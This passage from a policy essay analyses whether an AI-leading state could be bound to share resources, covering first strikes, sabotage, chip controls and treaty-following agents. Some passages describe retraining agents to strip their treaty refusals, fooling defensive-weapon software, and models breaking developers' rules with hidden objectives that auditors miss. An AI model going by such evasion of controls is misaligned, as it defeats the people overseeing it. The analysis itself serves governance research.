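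*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" during a rapid intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. But B goes through the same acceleration four months later and catches up once A runs into limits. A's advantage therefore peaks only briefly, and A would have to use that time to do something B could not reverse.

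Whether progress accelerates this much depends on the strength of the loop. If a year's worth of progress speeds up research enough to yield another six months' worth, which yields three more months' worth, and so on, the total is only two years' worth. If each step yields 90% as much as the one before, the total is ten years' worth. If each step yields at least as much as the last, progress continues until something else runs short, such as chips or electricity.

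Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that judgement, and people still supervised the work. The two findings are compatible because AI can do a growing share of research without each gain producing an equally large further gain.

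The gaps between developers also look small. Epoch AI estimates that models with published weights trail the best closed models by about four months. Anyone can run a published model, so this limits how far B can fall behind, as long as developers keep publishing and A isn't keeping much better models to itself. (The second condition is hard for B to check.)

Espionage would narrow the gap further, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that once AI systems have replaced human researchers, hardly any people will know the secrets, and no human spy can join a company staffed by AI. That seems right about leaks, but B could still try to hack the data centre or copy what it can learn from A's products.

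### An economy that outgrows the rest

Countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that after AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so a larger economy would increase its lead over a smaller one. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace of growth.

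Suppose that A starts with 60% of the world's output, B has the rest, they do not trade, and A's output takes ten years to double for the first time.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The equation gives A infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe growth before resources or technology run out. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

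Trade makes a decisive lead harder to gain. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Forethought finds this plausible for a leader in AI, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. (If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%.) No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. A country whose economy was doubling every year might accept that loss, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that let it keep pulling away.

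Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what leaders had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The leader's AI would also be most valuable where workers and factories already exist, and most of those are abroad. For example, American AI systems might teach workers in Germany to build better robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending existing export controls on chips.

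Such a bloc would have its own commitment problem. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, nothing would stop 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might not join, unless a shared ideology or a credible promise held the bloc together.

A temporary economic lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to claim the resources that the 70/30 deal covers. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If A had 90% of world output when collecting the rest became feasible, and claimed sunlight in proportion to its share of output, A would own 90% of it even after B's technology caught up. It is unclear whether A could take more than that. Forethought thinks the first to arrive might have an advantage, but other countries might also refuse to let one country take everything.

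A could follow this path without attacking anyone or breaking an existing international norm. B would have no invasion to resist, so a promise to share is especially important here.

### Removing a rival's ability to retaliate

Even a country with 99% of world output could lose its cities to a rival's nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To escape deterrence, the leading country would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of its rival's weapons at once in a disarming first strike.

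*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what state A would need to do to disarm state B in a first strike. A would have to prevent B from launching its missiles when it detected the attack, sink B's submarines within minutes, hit its mobile launchers, destroy its silos and shoot down any missiles that survived. A's leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

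Pimpale argues that high costs, not physics, have kept countries from being able to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the leading country. That country could then build radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

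The accounts that Pimpale cites for two launch companies suggest a smaller saving. The companies spent 28% to 48% of their money on research, 21% to 22% on administration, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching rockets. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require removing between two thirds and four fifths of the remaining costs, which include welding, launch crews and materials. Some of that is possible. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. But even a tenfold cut would only bring the cost of the $10 million interceptor down to that of the missile. Pimpale's example of a winning defence uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

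A rich enough leader could defend itself without the cost advantage. If B added 1,000 missiles for $1 billion, A would need $10 billion of interceptors at the old prices. But if A's economy were twenty times as large as B's, A would be spending only half as large a share of its economy as B. Rapid industrial growth could therefore undermine deterrence even if AI never made weapons much cheaper.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) doubt in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that any of this would give an attacker enough confidence to strike. AI could help analysts search satellite images for mobile launchers, but the defender could respond with decoys, nets over roads, faster vehicles and false signals. Submarines moving slowly at depth are very hard to distinguish from ocean noise. Some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock. Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to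 track and hit hundreds of objects travelling at twenty times the speed of sound. Even if missile defences became impenetrable, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani pointed out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours that the attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target. They consider cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders perhaps the most plausible route, since hackers might reach systems that bombs cannot, but think near-certainty of success would still be extremely hard to achieve. Even a 95% effective first strike would not free the attacker from deterrence.

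Suppose B has 1,000 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 50, and defences that stopped 90% of those would let five through, each of which could destroy much of a city. To have a 90% chance that no warhead got through, A would need about a 99.99% probability of stopping each of the 1,000, whether by strike or defence. A strike and a defence that were each 99% effective would barely achieve this if every failure were independent, but in practice failures would cluster. Pimpale notes that one submarine can carry hundreds of warheads, so missing a single boat could undo the plan.

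Other analysts reach similar conclusions. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, judges a decisive lead unlikely because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025, edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues) that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side that is hiding by making military deception more effective (Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

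These arguments depend on B being able to respond in time. B can put up nets and decoys quickly, but submarines take much longer to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. In a scenario from a paper published by OpenAI, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the sensors would have had a century's worth of progress, about fifty years more than the submarines' planned service life allows for. If only one side had those sensors, the other would have little time to replace its fleet.

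The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia and China, which rely more on mobile launchers. A breakthrough in undersea sensing would therefore endanger the United States more than it would China.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could change their assessment. Their argument is strong if the rival is a few months ahead and has to build everything through ordinary procurement, but weaker if the rival has a much larger economy and years of extra technical progress. Even a false belief that deterrence is failing could be dangerous, because a state that feared for its arsenal might prepare to launch sooner.

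### Sabotage before a lead forms

B could also try to stop A before B had to find out whether its own deterrent still worked. Mutual assured AI malfunction, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on this threat. If the threat were believable, nobody would try to gain sole control of superintelligence.

The measures Pimpale lists vary widely in risk. B could disrupt A's supply chain, corrupt its training data or interfere with a training run. It could also bomb data centres or attack researchers, which would probably start a war. All of these work only if B acts early, since bombing the data centre where A trained a model does little good if A has copies of the weights elsewhere.

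The earlier signalling example, in which B loses 20 in a war and 80 if A breaks its word, can show when B would carry out the threat. Suppose an open attack on A's data centres means war and has a 50% chance of stopping the project. B gains from attacking only if it puts the chance that A's project would otherwise lead to domination above 50%. If B loses only 2 by covert sabotage, which works a quarter of the time, it gains from sabotage once it puts that chance above 10%. B would therefore start to interfere long before it was willing to fight, and A might face constant sabotage of projects that posed no threat.

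To know when to act, B must also judge how close A is. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Nuclear deterrence allows for more error, because each side can wait for an attack and still retaliate. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, B could lose everything by waiting too long. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that strategists have no body of theory for AI comparable to the one for nuclear weapons, although much of the older work remains useful.

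In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest nearly the opposite, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. This follows the logic of Cold War forces that could survive a first strike, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction works only if each side's projects remain easy to damage. If only one bloc protected its data centres, the threat of attack would deter only the other.

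Sabotage also works better against some routes to a lead than others. A single secret project running on one cluster is a clear target if B can find it, but an economy that is outgrowing the rest of the world is not, and B would have trouble presenting an attack on A's factories as defensive. Perhaps B can best use the threat of sabotage to gain time for a deal, while A still has a project that B could disrupt.

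### Three kinds of lead

"Decisive" can describe very different situations, and a promise to share resources would face different pressures in each.

| A's position | What A could do | What B could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | Reach new weapons and resources first | Catch up, race, or withhold parts A needs |
| Large lead, retaliation intact | Outproduce B many times over and claim most new resources | Destroy A's cities |
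| Lead that removes retaliation | Disarm or conquer B at a cost A would accept | Nothing that A could not defeat |

If A's lead is temporary, a breach restarts a race that A is favoured to win but could lose. In Aarne and Petrie's payoff model, W, the chance that the first defector wins, is then between one half and one. This case best fits the evidence available in October 2026, when gaps between models are small and feedback loops cannot yet sustain themselves. But if A used a brief lead to claim most of the solar system, the effects would last long after B caught up.

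If A gained a large lead but B could still retaliate, B would remain independent but poor. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to impose its wishes on either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. But North Korea has not gotten a share of American wealth by having those weapons. B could credibly threaten to retaliate if A invaded, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a missed delivery of solar power would be much harder to believe.

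The threat of nuclear war might still have some effect. By the earlier calculation, a leader with logarithmic values keeps the 70/30 deal if a breach carries at least about a 4% chance of ruin, while one that values resources linearly keeps it only if the chance is at least 30%. A cautious A might think there was a 4% risk that a dispute over B's share would escalate to nuclear war. A 30% risk is hard to imagine, since B would also be destroying itself.

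If A could remove B's ability to retaliate, A would face almost no risk of ruin from B and could take both the 3,000 units and B's territory. This is a decisive lead in the full sense, and probably the hardest kind to achieve. It might also be the easiest for B to see coming, because A would first have to put thousands of satellites and interceptors into orbit. The warning would help B only if B still had something A needed or could still disrupt the construction.

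## What each mechanism does once one party has a decisive lead

Each mechanism binds A through something it needs: agents that carry out its orders, chips that B can lock, or parts that only B makes. A can escape by replacing that thing. Once A starts to do so, the agreement holds only if B notices and responds before A finishes, and if A would lose more from the response than the 3,000 units it would gain by escaping.

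How much B can do in that time depends on the kind of lead. If A's lead is temporary, B can abandon the agreement too and try to catch up. The commitment may then not have to last long because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If A has outgrown B but B can still retaliate, B can protect its territory but probably not its share. If B can no longer retaliate, a mechanism that depends on A fearing B's response is useless. B could not count on a later recovery either. *AGI and Lock-in* calls it implausible that a new technology would let a powerless group overthrow a dominant coalition that can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes.

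### Agents that uphold the treaty

If A's agents refused to break the treaty, A could copy their weights and train the refusals out of the copy. This might take days, and B could not see it from outside the data centre. If the blocs had locked the weights away, A could train a new model, which would take the cluster in the earlier examples just under twelve days.

To take B's power, though, A would have to put the unbound model in charge of its collectors, rockets and army, not just run it in a data centre. Early on this would be easy, because people and ordinary software would still do most of the work and A could give each newly automated job to unbound copies. It would be much harder if treaty-following agents already ran the weapons, the factories and the AI research. Aarne and Petrie, writing about civilian control of the armed forces, remark that if a country's military is largely AI-based,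 whoever controls the AI has de facto control of the country. This could also protect B, because if A's weapons run on agents that refuse to breach the treaty, A's government cannot use them to take B's share.

A could replace those agents. Suppose they bring in 80% of A's 1,000 units a year and A replaces them steadily over twelve months. A would lose about 400 units and make that up within 16 months of the breach by keeping B's 300 a year. A party that is years ahead could do this and keep its lead. If A's lead were only a few months, B might catch up during the year of disruption.

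Weapons may be quicker to convert than an economy. If A had a million drones and a technician needed an hour to swap the chip that controls each one, 10,000 technicians working eight hours a day would finish in twelve and a half days. Aarne and Petrie list as an open question how to build the controlling chip into a weapon so that its owner cannot replace it when a war starts, and how other states could check this without learning too much about the weapon.

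If opening a drone destroyed it, A would have to build a new fleet, and the agents running its factories would refuse to help. Gaps in coverage matter a great deal, because one shipyard that people still run, or one laboratory whose agents never learned the treaty, gives A a place to start. The treaty could also require the agents to report forbidden orders to B, so that B has warning.

With coverage this complete, the agents could protect B even after B had lost the ability to retaliate, because they work inside A's forces and need nothing from B. Patchy coverage would only slow A down.

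### Chips and the signatures that control them

B would have the best view of A's new chip factories. The time B would have to react to chips made without the security unit depends on how fast the chip stock grows. At the ten-month doubling time used earlier, the restricted chips fall below 30% of the total after about 17 months. If AI-run factories cut the doubling time to two months, this takes three and a half months, barely longer than one licence period.

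Party A could find a flaw in the security unit without Party B knowing, and exploit it when it suited A best. If the chips enforce rules, Party B's chips would stay bound by them for longer than a party with a decisive lead would need to use that lead.

Better algorithms are equally hard to see, and A would break no rule by finding them. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips on the day the blocs sign, and that A has hidden 3,125 chips from the census, which is far too few. If the computing needed halves every year, then after five years the hidden chips could train such a model as fast as the 100,000 could at signing. If A's AI researchers halve it three times a year, the hidden chips could do this after 20 months.

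A small breach during a temporary lead need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover as long as the violation hasn't given the violator too large an advantage, perhaps after a period of more intrusive inspections. Trust would still be hard to restore, since parties that discover one secret data centre will wonder how many others exist.

Requiring B's signature on every licence renewal gives B leverage over A only while A depends on the restricted chips. During that time, B can threaten to erase its signing key, which requires no army. The key is a short number that B could delete in a moment, even during an invasion. If both blocs have to sign each renewal, A's chips would then lock when the current licence expired, and nobody could unlock them. A could perhaps frighten B into signing, but only before B erased the key.

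B's threat to withhold its signature is harder to believe because B's own chips would lock too. A can also wait until less than 30% of its income comes from chips that need B's signature, since it would then rather lose those chips than pay.

### Things that B holds

Splitting the model weights would delay A by about a week, the time the example cluster needs to do 60% of a training run. Chips held abroad might take five to eight months to replace, depending on how many A had deposited. Parts for chip factories would take the longest to replace, probably years if A had never made them.

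A could shorten that delay by stockpiling. If A bought two extra years' supply of a part before breaking the agreement, B's embargo would do nothing for two years. B would have some warning, because it would be filling the orders. It could limit sales to what A's known factories use, although A would presumably object.

If A could disarm B, it could also try to take the chips deposited with B and B's parts factories by force. B could destroy the chips first, but A would soon make more. Losing a parts factory would hurt A more, because A would have to learn how to rebuild it. Even so, B would be threatening to destroy its own industry to delay A, and A might decide it could wait.

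The same applies to anything A has already handed over. B keeps the benefit of power it has used, but it keeps a field of collectors, or a model on sealed devices, only as long as A cannot or will not take them.

| Mechanism | A's ways out | Would B see it? | Temporary lead | Large lead, B can retaliate | B cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | Retrain a copy: days. Replace the agents across the economy: perhaps a year | Not the retraining; probably the replacement | Delay may cost A its lead | A can afford the delay | Holds only if the agents run A's weapons, factories and research |
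| Rules on chips | Use a flaw: hours. Make enough new chips: about 17 months. Better algorithms: gradual | Only the new factories | Holds unless A has found a flaw | Weakens with each new chip | Fails |
| Several signatures | Stop depending on the restricted chips: about 17 months | Yes, if B is watching the factories | B can lock A's chips | Holds while over 30% of A's income needs B's signature | B can still erase its key, until A can do without it |
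| Divided custody | Weights: a week. Chips abroad: 5 to 8 months. Chip parts: probably years | Yes, except for the weights | Strong if B makes essential parts | Holds until A can make the parts | A may seize what B holds, or wait |

*The 17 months assume that A's computing power doubles every ten months and that all its new chips are unrestricted. The other times come from the earlier examples.*

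### Weapons that can only defend

Some proposals directly address the last column. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits that restrict or prevent its use in an attack. Defenders have traditionally needed weapons that also work for attacking, but a weapon with good enough sensors and software might fire only when someone else had attacked first. If all of A's weapons worked this way, A could be far stronger than B and still unable to conquer it.

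Even imperfect shields would make B safer if a defensive strike by A would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail.

B would need proof that the weapons had these limits, that A could not remove them, and that A was not building replacements without them. Shields would also have to make up a large enough part of A's arsenal. Suppose A's economy is twenty times the size of B's and their armed forces are in the same proportion. Even if nine tenths of A's weapons were shields, the remaining tenth would be twice the size of B's entire arsenal.

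The remaining tenth causes another problem. Even interceptors that can only shoot down incoming missiles could help A attack, because if A struck first with its ordinary weapons, the interceptors would then stop B's retaliation. Aarne and Petrie list advanced missile defence among the technologies that would foreseeably undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. To protect B, the interceptors would have to stay switched off whenever the incoming missiles were a response to A's own attack, so their software would have to determine who had started the war.

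Both sides would try to fool that software. A could stage an attack on itself to trigger its shields, and B could try to hide a real attack to keep them off. Patell and Guest add that each side would have an incentive to negotiate for whichever test it secretly knew how to cheat.

They think a narrower rule might be easier to agree on and harder to fool. For example, an intercontinental missile could disable itself on entering B's airspace, which only requires it to establish its position. This could suit a resource-sharing agreement quite well. If B's 30% were its own collectors in a marked region of space, A's weapons could have a rule against entering that region. A could still try to feed its missiles a false position, and the rule would not stop A from attacking with a weapon that never enters the region, such as a laser.

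Third parties could also undermine the agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Similarly, if a bloc outside the agreement built up forces that A's shields could not cope with, A would have a genuine reason to build ordinary weapons, which it could then also use against B.

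### Destroying the leader's own assets

Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, in which A's own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure would lock or break down on credible evidence that A had launched a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. This works like a deposit abroad, except that the switch replaces the foreign host, so A keeps its assets at home and has no host to attack.

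Rivals may already have a cruder version of this switch. Patell and Guest mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure. The United States removes such access when it finds it, but under this proposal A would agree to leave the switch alone, and B could check that it had.

For the 70/30 deal, the trigger could be a missed delivery of power, which is much easier to detect than aggression. The penalty is harder to get right, particularly if it is temporary. Suppose A expects 1,000 units a year for fifty years, owes B 300 of those units each year, and values resources linearly. A would prefer to pay only if the switch shut off half of its income for more than 30 years, or all of it for more than 15. A could probably build replacements in that time.

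The closest legal precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one party told the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China said this was invalid. States still had to carry out those sanctions themselves, whereas a switch inside A's data centres would work without anyone's cooperation.

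That also makes it dangerous. If the sensors had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly reporting a breach, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Bringing that below 1% would require a daily chance under about 1 in 360,000. The parties could add an override, as the Security Council has, but then a party with a decisive lead might be able to force others to use it.

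B would also have an incentive to cause a false alarm, since that could cripple its rival without an attack. Patell and Guest compare this with fooling a shield. Keeping a shield from activating requires hiding a signal, and jamming might be enough. Setting off a switch requires faking a signal, which is hard if the trigger is a message with a secure signature. But if the trigger relies on physical sensors such as radar, faking a signal may be easier than hiding one completely.

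Finally, A could build new data centres that lack the switch. The cost of building them would discourage A a little. Patell and Guest also suggest that the discovery of such a data centre could set off the switch, but then a dispute over a single building could shut down much of A's economy. That risk might be acceptable if the penalty started small and grew while the dispute continued, but A would use that time to build more.

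### Guarantees of sovereignty without equality

Most ways to keep A and B roughly equal require A to give up a large technological advantage. Aarne and Petrie think a leading state would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee, an assurance that its AI development will not threaten other states' independence even if it becomes far more powerful than they are.

A promise to let the loser keep its existing holdings is much easier to honor than a 70/30 split. In Forethought's example, the loser's holdings fall from 10 units to 1. A guarantee that it keeps all 10 would take about 10 of the winner's 10,000 units, so even a leader that values resources linearly would prefer to keep its word if a breach carried a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Under the 70/30 deal, that chance would have to be 30%. A few surviving missiles, or doubts about whether a first strike would work, might therefore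 be enough to protect B's territory but not its share under the deal.

The promise is also worth much less than the 70/30 deal. With logarithmic values and even odds, each side would value the promise as much as receiving 316 units for certain, compared with 4,583 for the 70/30 deal and 100 for no deal. These figures also assume that A wants B's territory only for its resources. If A feared that B might one day catch up, it would have more to gain from conquest.

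Aarne and Petrie describe two forms the guarantee could take. A could promise not to develop technology that would undermine B's nuclear deterrent. For known technologies, there is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. For unforeseen technologies, B would need to monitor A's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on chips with security units eventually do most of the research, but it would still be intrusive and very difficult.

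Alternatively, A could promise not to deploy other kinds of powerful offensive weapons, which would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. A drone controlled by a language model might be able to distinguish attack from defence, and its developers could train it to refuse to attack. Aarne and Petrie count this among their most speculative ideas. They ask, for instance, whether destroying missiles on enemy territory would count as defence, though they hope that conquering the territory could not. It would also be hard for a chip to detect whether the drone it controlled was carrying parcels or bombs.

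A could add commitments at home. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rulebooks of American AI models, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Such laws would need careful wording, because an AI-designed first strike might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. A 2014 Senate bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. These measures could reassure a nervous rival today, but a government with a decisive lead could repeal or ignore them.

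Aarne and Petrie warn that this whole approach may not protect the trailing state from technologies that neither side foresaw. Suppose B lets A press ahead on condition that A avoids the technologies that both currently foresee threatening deterrence. By the time unforeseen ones appear, B will be "at a massive overall technological and economic disadvantage". If B still has nuclear weapons, it could use them to push for a more equal arrangement, but from a weaker bargaining position. Aarne and Petrie therefore think trailing states may prefer to use their economic and military leverage while they still have it.

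In Forethought's growth model, B could lose that leverage late and suddenly. In the earlier example, B's share of world output falls from 40% to 25% in the first fifteen years and then to about 8% in the next four. A government in B that judged the danger by the first fifteen years would think it had decades left to bargain. If B wants part of the new resources, it should ask for them when it asks for the guarantee. Once A has the lead, it is likely to keep only the guarantee, because that takes few of its resources.

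A might worry about having reliable ways to bind itself. Patell and Guest note that rivals can pressure a state that has them to make unreasonable commitments as well as reasonable ones.

### What it would take to bind a party already ahead

Many of the mechanisms are most useful before anyone has a decisive lead, when they can stop one from forming. These include caps on training runs or total chips, shared models, mutual vetoes and joint projects. Aarne and Petrie's proposal to keep armed forces at roughly their current size, for example by agreeing not to build huge fleets of drones, would also help prevent a decisive lead. Other states could check compliance fairly easily without special chips. The proposal would help less if AI could win wars through better strategy, hacking or persuasion, without new weapons, or if a country could quickly arm its civilian drones.

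None of these measures could undo an existing lead. A training cap, for instance, does nothing about weapons A has already designed. A mechanism must meet three other conditions to bind A after it has pulled ahead.

The mechanism has to be in place before either party has a decisive lead. Afterwards, A would be giving up 3,000 units and B would have little to offer in return. On Forethought's figures, a favourite stops preferring the 70/30 deal once its chance of winning passes about 96%, so the deadline comes before A is certain to win. A project to put security units on chips that started in October 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2034 by the estimates given earlier, and an intelligence explosion might give one side a large lead in less time than that.

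The treaty has to cover A's hard power. B's 30% is safe only if A's forces, including any it builds later, cannot take it. If the treaty bound the collectors but exempted the army, A could use the army to seize the collectors. Secret weapons programmes are the most obvious gap. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could bar its most secretive military programmes, which are disclosed to only a few members of Congress, from handling weapons derived from AI. That would widen domestic oversight but would not let B inspect the programmes.

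A must also be unable to replace the mechanism before others can react. Parts for chip factories might meet this condition for a few years, and deposited chips for a few months. If B cannot retaliate, no amount of warning is enough, so the mechanism itself has to stop A from building a replacement. Treaty-following agents that ran A's weapons, factories and AI research could do this, because A would need their help to get rid of them. Active shields might do it if A's factories could make only shields. A switch that destroyed A's assets would have to cover new assets as well as old ones.

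Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment is difficult when the leader is certain to gain a decisive lead, though it may be feasible with a great deal of policy effort and several technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about combining several measures than about relying on any single one. If three mechanisms each had a 70% chance of failing and failed independently, all three would fail only 34% of the time. But A's best unbound AI could look for a way around all three at once, so the chance that they all fail would probably be closer to 70%.

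The conditions may also be hard to meet together. It would be unwise to hand an army to treaty-following agents today, because models break their own developers' rules in a noticeable share of tests and auditors often miss hidden objectives. By the time the agents are good enough, one bloc may already be ahead. The blocs could reduce this problem by installing the agents in stages. Whenever either bloc automated a type of weapon, a group of factories or a part of its AI research, it would use agents that both had trained and tested. Each stage would give B some evidence about whether A intended to continue.
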